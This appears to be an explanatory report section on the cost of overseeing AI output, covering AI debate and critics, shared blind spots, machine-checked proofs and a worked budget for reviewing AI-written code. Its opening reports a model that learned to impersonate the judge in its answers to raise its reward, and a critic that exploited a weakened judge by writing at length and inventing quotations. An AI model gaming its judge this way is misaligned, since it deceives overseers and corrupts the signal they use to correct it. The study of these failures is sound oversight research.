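Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it did so in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

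The steady accuracy could save more human labor than the higher peak. Without it, someone needs correctly labeled answers to detect when accuracy starts to fall and stop the training. With 500 labels, the margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way, so a two-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

Debate also needed people to notice when the critic was exploiting the judge. In early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques above a word limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations that the judge often accepted, though letting the first debater reply helped. Engineers could spot these tricks partly because they knew the right answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but false arguments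 may be much harder to detect in subjects without clear right answers, where AI feedback would save the most expert time.

### AI critics for human and AI reviewers

A critic can also help with a single decision, without any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy criticize the solution, and a weaker model decide whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, lowering the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points with little change in false alarms. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so further rounds of argument would have used more computing time for little gain.

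In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves. In one pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined when there was no critic, but in 16–31% when there was one. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before relying on a critic. Their explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

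A critic may increase the time per item when a person makes the final decision. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a company's review of AI-generated video ads, in which AI judges flagged possible faults in how a product appeared.

| | With AI findings | Without AI findings |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per ad | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Cost per review at $20 an hour | about $1.40 | about $1.00 |
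| Scenes marked wrong | 58% | 26% |

The extra time alone doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers without the findings who took at least 4.1 minutes still marked only 35% of scenes. The AI judges' findings may have drawn attention to real faults, or they may have led reviewers to mark faults that weren't there. The study can't distinguish these effects because it only compares reviewers' marks with other reviewers' marks. It also compares the majority verdict of reviewers who had the findings with the average of individual reviewers who didn't. Planting known faults in some ads would give a clearer answer.

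The time spent reading an AI assistant's findings matters most when the human check is short. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case in which one side may win because the other hasn't responded. Spending one more minute on an assistant's findings would increase the time per case by about a quarter, unless the assistant saved staff time elsewhere in the file.

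### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

AI checkers are cheap enough to read everything, but running a mediocre one several times works poorly if it shares the blind spots of the AI system it checks. Suppose the system produces 10,000 items, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of errors of any kind. Ten errors remain, and a second independent check would leave one. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from a shared blind spot and the checker catches none of them. It catches 54 of the other 60, leaving 46 errors in total. A second check of the same kind removes about five more, but no number of repeats can bring the total below 40.

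The remaining errors are also expensive for people to find because they are scattered through nearly 10,000 items that the checker approved. Reviewing a sample of 500 at six minutes each takes 50 hours, and the sample will contain about 2.3 errors. At a 70% detection rate and $50 an hour, each error caught costs roughly $1,500, twice the $714 in the original example. The review may still be worth the cost if several of the errors have the same cause, because fixing it could remove the rest.

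The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some evidence that adding copies of the same model to a panel of judges improves accuracy little. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When the researchers instead assigned each of the seven judges one of five models at random, discussing a debate raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven identical judges became slightly less accurate. The researchers had instructed the judges to start from particular beliefs, some of them false, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

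Using a checker from another developer is a sensible precaution, but the two models may still make the same mistakes because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A checker from the same family can still help. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, both models came from the same family, and the critic helped in three. A company can measure the overlap in mistakes on its own work by giving both models items with known errors and counting how many of the author model's mistakes the checker approves.

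### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules, rather than whether the argument sounds right. Someone first writes a precise statement, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", and then a person or an AI system writes a proof of it in a formal language such as Lean. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are particularly well suited to writing proofs, because if a model makes up a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

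The checker also avoids the main weakness of cross-examination. It examines every step, so nobody has to find the faulty one.

Formal verification used to take too much labor to be practical for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives figures for seL4, an operating system kernel (the system's core). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 4.6 hours per line of code. Inspecting the same code at the median rate in the Lucent experiment would have taken about 190 hours. The proof took around 200 times as much labor, but it also ruled out whole classes of error, which no inspection can do.

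AI can now do part of this work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of Claude Code by the formal methods company Galois, reports that the agent completed many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

People still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. For example, a proof might show that a library (code that other programs reuse) can't crash with a memory error, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. The proof also wouldn't show that the library calculates the right result.

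Mistakes in the statement to be proved can be easy to overlook. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts a list of customers, and the statement requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same customers as the input. If one AI system writes the program, the statement and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding, and the checker will accept the result. The obvious safeguard is to have a person write or approve the statement.

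Mathematics is an easier case than software. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months of painstaking work to verify. But the theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can confirm in minutes that a formal version means the same thing. In software, a full description of what a payroll system should do might be as long as the program.

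If an engineer needed two hours to review the statements for each of 100 libraries, the review would take 200 hours, a small fraction of the labor that went into seL4. The two hours are a guess, and so is the share of faulty statements the engineer would notice. A company could measure that share by deleting a necessary condition from some of the statements before the review. For other kinds of work, such as deciding whether a post is a threat or a joke, nobody knows how to write such a statement.

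## An oversight budget for AI-written code, worked through

Most software has no complete formal specification, so no one can prove it correct, and people still have to read some of the code that AI agents write. How much they can read depends on the oversight budget, which is the money and qualified human hours available for checking AI output. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 code changes a week, averaging 66 lines each.

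| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Average lines per change | 66 | Assumed, but close to the median of 61 at the company that doubled its output |
| Reading speed | 300 lines an hour | Documented as Smart Bear's advice, at the slow end of its range |
| Reviewing time per person | 10 hours a week | Documented as the top of the median range in the survey by Newman and colleagues |
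| Cost of a reviewer | $100 an hour | Assumed |
| Detection rate | 70% | Assumed |
| Error rate | 1% of changes | Assumed |
| Share of changes an AI reviewer flags | 5% | Assumed |
| Share of all errors in the flagged changes | 80% | Assumed |
| Share of the gravest errors in the flagged changes | 30% | Assumed |

The true average is probably above 66 lines, because a few very long changes can pull an average far above the median. Changes are also getting longer. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in an analysis by the software company DX, and that lines per change at Meta rose by 106% in a year. If the average doubles, every human reading cost below also doubles.

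### Reading every change

At 300 lines an hour, a 66-line change takes about 13 minutes and costs $22 to read. Reading all 100,000 changes takes 22,000 hours and costs $2.2 million a week. If each person has ten good reviewing hours a week, the company needs 2,200 reviewers. They catch 700 of the 1,000 errors, at a cost of about $3,140 per error caught.

Whether 2,200 reviewers is too many depends on how many people work with the agents. Developers at the company that doubled its output each opened about ten pull requests a week. At that rate, producing 100,000 changes a week would take about 9,800 developers, and each would have only 2.2 hours of reading a week. If 1,000 engineers ran the same volume of agent work, each would have 22 hours of reading a week, more than twice what they could do well. Rising output per person makes full human review impractical, so a large company can reach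 that point later than a small one whose engineers rely more on agents.

### Reading a random sample

Under the formula auditors use, reviewers have to read 4,279 randomly chosen changes and find no errors to rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. That takes 941 hours and costs $94,100. The error rate could still be just under 0.1%, which would let through nearly 100 errors a week.

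Reading the sample would turn up about 30 errors, or 3% of all errors. If the 70% detection rate is right, the company could then estimate its true error rate at roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Each error caught costs $3,140, the same as in a full reading, so the sample is mainly useful for showing when an agent has become less reliable. The company can then stop using that agent or read more of its work.

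The company could also spread the sample over four weeks and pay about $23,500 a week. The result would then describe the whole month, so it would be misleading if the company switched to a new model halfway through.

### Letting AI choose what people read

If an AI reviewer checks every change first and flags 5% of them, people have 5,000 changes to read. That takes 1,100 hours and costs $110,000. The flagged changes contain 80% of the errors and people catch 70% of those, so the company catches 56% of all errors, at $196 each. About one flagged change in six contains an error, compared with one in a hundred overall, which should help the human reviewers stay alert.

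At an assumed $1 per change, the AI reviewer adds $100,000 a week and brings the cost per error caught to $375. It would have to cost $16.50 per change for this method to cost as much per error caught as reading everything.

The average catch rate doesn't show how well the method catches the most serious errors, such as a flaw that exposes customers' records. If the AI reviewer flags only 30% of these errors, people catch 21% of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 weekly errors are this serious. Six reach human reviewers, who catch about four, and the other 14 are among the 95,000 changes that nobody reads.

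A full reading would catch about ten more of the grave errors and 130 more of the ordinary ones, for an extra $1.99 million. If an ordinary error costs $1,000 to repair later, the extra reading is worth paying for only if a grave error does more than about $190,000 of damage.

A cheaper improvement is to have people read every change to the most sensitive code, such as logins and payments, whatever the AI reviewer finds. If those changes make up 5% of the total and contain 80% of the grave errors, reading them costs at most another $110,000. The company would then catch about 12 of the 20 grave errors instead of four, at roughly $14,000 per additional error. Both percentages are guesses, but a company could estimate them from its past incidents.

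Random checks would be slow to reveal the AI reviewer's weakness. A weekly sample of 4,279 unflagged changes would turn up a grave error only about once every two weeks. Planting 50 grave errors in test changes and counting how many the AI reviewer flags would give a rough estimate of how many it misses the same day. Someone would have to write those errors, but human reviewers wouldn't need to read them.

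### Paying people to settle disputes

In debate, one AI system would defend each change and another would try to name a faulty step, leaving a person to judge only the disputed steps. If N is the number of changes, q the share that end in a dispute, h the hours a person needs per dispute and w the hourly cost, then

weekly cost = N · q · h · w

| Share of changes disputed | 6 minutes per dispute | 30 minutes per dispute | 2 hours per dispute |
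|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $1 million | $4 million |

The most expensive combination costs 400 times as much as the cheapest, and nearly twice as much as reading everything. No company has published either number for code. Six minutes might be enough to decide whether a function handles an empty list correctly, but a dispute over whether two parts of a program can interfere with each other could take far more than two hours.

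The dispute rate also depends on how developers train the critic. A critic that is rewarded for every successful objection and not penalized for bad ones will object to almost everything. At a 5% dispute rate, with 80% of the errors among the disputed changes, reviewers would face 800 justified objections and 4,200 unjustified ones. If they judged 88% of disputes correctly, the highest accuracy in the experiments on science fiction stories, they would catch 704 errors and wrongly reject about 500 good changes. That would match the detection rate of a full reading at a fraction of the price, but there is no evidence that reviewers would judge disputes about code as accurately.

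The next table compares the four methods. For debate, it assumes a 5% dispute rate, 30 minutes per dispute, and the same 80%, 30% and 70% as for AI review. Costs include only human time.

| Method | Hours per week | Cost per week | Errors caught | Gravest errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 22,000 | $2.2 million | 70% | 70% | $3,140 |
| Random sample | 941 | $94,100 | 3% | 3% | $3,140 |
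| AI review first | 1,100 | $110,000 | 56% | 21% | $196 |
| Debate | 2,500 | $250,000 | 56% | 21% | $446 |

On these assumptions, debate is just a more expensive form of AI review. It would be worth the extra cost only if the critic found more of the grave errors or the arguments helped people judge them better.

The most sensible starting point is to have AI review the changes, have people read a small random sample of those it doesn't flag, and require people to read all changes to sensitive code. With a full-size sample, these three measures would cost a little over $300,000 a week in human time, about a seventh of the cost of reading everything.

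### Which input matters most

The basic formula for cost per error caught still applies, but the time per change is now its length divided by the reading speed. Doubling the wage, halving the reading speed or halving the detection rate would therefore each double the cost per error caught. The three inputs differ in how uncertain they are and in what else they affect.

| Input changed | Hours per week | Cost per week | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
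|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | $2.2 million | 700 | $3,140 |
| 500 lines an hour | 13,200 | $1.3 million | 700 | $1,890 |
| 45 lines an hour | 145,200 | $14.5 million | 700 | $20,700 |
| $50 an hour | 22,000 | $1.1 million | 700 | $1,570 |
| $200 an hour | 22,000 | $4.4 million | 700 | $6,290 |
| 90% detection | 22,000 | $2.2 million | 900 | $2,440 |
| 35% detection | 22,000 | $2.2 million | 350 | $6,290 |

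Reading speed matters most. The 500 lines an hour is the top of Smart Bear's recommended range, and the 45 comes from formal inspections at Lucent, counting everyone's time, including meetings. The first figure is 11 times the second, and reading speed, unlike the wage, also changes how many people the company has to find.

The detection rate is easy to neglect because it does not affect the cost of reviewing every change, but it does affect the cost of sampling. If reviewers caught 35% of errors instead of 70%, the company would need a clean sample of 8,558 changes instead of 4,279 for the same assurance. Detection and speed are also linked, since a reviewer who skims at 500 lines an hour may no longer catch 70% of the errors.

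With AI review first, the quality of the AI reviewer matters more than any of these inputs. Perfect human reviewers would raise the share of grave errors caught from 21% to only 30%, because the AI flags only 30% of grave errors and humans never see the rest. If the AI flagged 60% of them without flagging more changes overall, the share caught would rise to 42% for the same human hours.

### Oversight compared with the AI bill

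The company that doubled its output spent about $19 per pull request on its main AI coding tool. Reading a 66-line change costs $22, so full human review would more than double the cost of each change. Having an AI review changes first would add $2.10 per change, about 11% of the spending on the coding tool. That includes an assumed $1 for the AI reviewer.

OpenAI's researchers use much more AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own staff use agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That money would pay for 24 hours of human review, enough to read 109 changes of 66 lines each. Reading all the code from a researcher's agents would therefore cost less than the AI, unless they make more than 109 such changes a day. But someone also has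 to judge whether the experiments make sense. List prices are also probably higher than what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

The bill is growing quickly. Fortune (2026) puts the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace in a longer series. A lab that set aside 10% of its AI spending for human checking could have paid for 36 minutes of review per researcher per day in August, and nearly two and a half hours in October. To keep to that rule, it would have to quadruple its supply of reviewers in about two months. It might find the computing power for its agents that quickly, but it could hardly train enough reviewers in that time.

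### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues build an economic theory on this difference. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / (K · (A + P))

where H is the task's complexity, K the available computing power, A public knowledge and P the company's own data. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w(S) · t / S

where S is the reviewer's experience, w the wage that such experience commands, and t the time before anyone learns whether the result was right. A compiler reports some errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to come to light. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it throughout.

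Computing power (K) appears only in the first formula. If K doubles three times, the cost of automating a task falls by seven-eighths, while the cost of checking it stays the same. In the example, the $19 of AI work would then cost about $2.40, and the share of the total cost spent on a full human reading would rise from 54% to 90%.

Experience makes checking faster, but may not make it cheaper. Suppose a beginner takes four hours to do a check at $50 an hour, which costs $200. An expert with twice the experience takes two hours. The expert's check costs $180 at $90 an hour, but $300 at $150 an hour. At the higher rate, the company would save money by using the beginner or skipping the check.

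A company will automate a task when c_A is below the wage, but will check the result only when c_H is below B, the most it will pay for safety. If B is $5 per change and a full reading costs $22, the company has a reason to release the code unread. Catalini and colleagues call such tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect it to grow as automation gets cheaper. They count only verified AI work as productive and treat the rest as a source of waste and hidden risk, so in their theory human checking limits how much the economy gains from AI.

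The paper's equations support a weaker claim than "strictly capped". The cost c_H is per task and doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If a fixed share of AI work is affordable to check, doubling the amount of AI work also doubles the amount verified. That growth slows only if checking gets more expensive, because experience is disappearing or experts' pay is rising. In issue 447 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark praises the paper's ideas but suspects that its theory sections are more for show than for support.

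Evidence from software companies makes a better case for the limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI and human effort start out with equal weight, this corresponds to

output = (½ · AI⁻³ + ½ · human⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI input then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26% unless people also do more. Both figures assume equal weights. The theory by Catalini and colleagues uses an elasticity of 1, which sets no ceiling, so output is more limited under the measured elasticity than in their theory.

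Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%, but the increase in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero and at most 12%. They trace this gap to code review, where reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

Their November update covers 655 firms and data up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). In the updated data, lines of code rose by 44% and finished work by about 14%, though the second result is of borderline significance. The time from submission to approval grew by 56%. In the update's five-year simulation, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if reviews continue at their present speed, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does.

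These studies measure the effects of the tools available at the time. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks.

### Where future reviewers come from

People become good reviewers partly by doing the routine work that AI now does. Catalini and colleagues argue that if companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain the experience to check AI later, a problem they call the missing junior loop. Experienced staff may speed up this decline by recording what they know in data that companies use to train AI.

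Catalini and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted people. Catalini and colleagues also cite research on robotic surgery, where trainees got less practice in the operating room and had to find other ways to learn. Catalini sums up the danger as "The ladder is breaking" in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*.

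That evidence shows fewer young people in certain jobs, but it doesn't establish a shortage of competent reviewers. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in engineering employment after firms adopted agents, but their estimate doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%, and stable totals could hide a shift from junior to senior staff.

A shortage caused by reduced hiring would also develop slowly. Suppose a company has 1,000 qualified reviewers, 50 of whom retire each year, and hires 50 beginners a year to replace them. Each beginner needs five years to qualify. If the company halves its hiring now, the number of reviewers won't change for five years, and after ten years it will still have 875. Over that period, growth in AI output is likely to put much more pressure on reviewers than the loss of 125 people. But the delay is also a problem, because once the company notices the shortage, it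 will need another five years to train replacements.

Catalini and colleagues propose replacing some of the lost experience with practice on AI-generated simulations. For code review, trainees could work on past changes with known errors, which would also measure their detection rate. Or they could read the weekly random sample before a senior reviewer does. At $50 an hour, the second option would add about $47,000 a week and give the company a second review to help estimate how many errors were missed.

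### Cheaper checks, more reviewers and later repairs

AI may reduce the cost of checking code as well as the cost of writing it. In the example, AI review cuts human reading by 95% and still catches four-fifths as many errors as a full reading. Osmani (2026) reports in *Agentic Code Review* that having agents sort incoming pull requests has changed how he spends his time. Ng writes in *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* that developers at the analytics company Jellyfish who used AI review had 20% fewer bugs each, and that reviewers asked them for 39% fewer changes. But their pull requests were also 82% smaller than other developers', which could explain both results. Jellyfish also sells software for measuring the effects of AI tools.

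Larger studies are less encouraging about the tools companies have now. Neither the survey by Newman and colleagues nor the November update by Chen and Stratton found any sign that reviewers' work had eased. In the update, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing, and it took longer than before.

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI system that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 14% said their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

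If reviewers become scarce, companies can also pay more for them or move people from writing code to reviewing it. The best evidence for this is again the November update, which estimates that coding work fell by 23% while review work rose by 43%. Since the number of lines rose by 44%, reviewers spent about as much time per line as before. By contrast, at the company that doubled its output, human comments fell far behind the volume of code. Woodruff suggests that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

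Moving people into review has limits. In the same data, people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews, so a new hire can't immediately replace an experienced colleague. Many developers also dislike the work. Houck cites research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, reading all 100,000 changes would take about 7,900 people instead of 2,200. Higher pay would persuade some of them to do more, but at $200 an hour the weekly bill would be $4.4 million, and part of the raise would only draw reviewers from other companies.

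Finally, many errors cost little to fix after release, and AI lowers that cost. By the example's figures, reading all the code isn't worth it if the errors caught would do less than $3,140 of damage on average. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, which suggests that the extra code did not cause a large increase in errors. Published mathematics can also be easy to correct. OpenAI released a set of AI-written results on October 6, 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

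Bug reports can miss the most expensive failures, and Woodruff notes that the study by Chen and Stratton has no data on outages. But one engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code. The engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code before accepting it.
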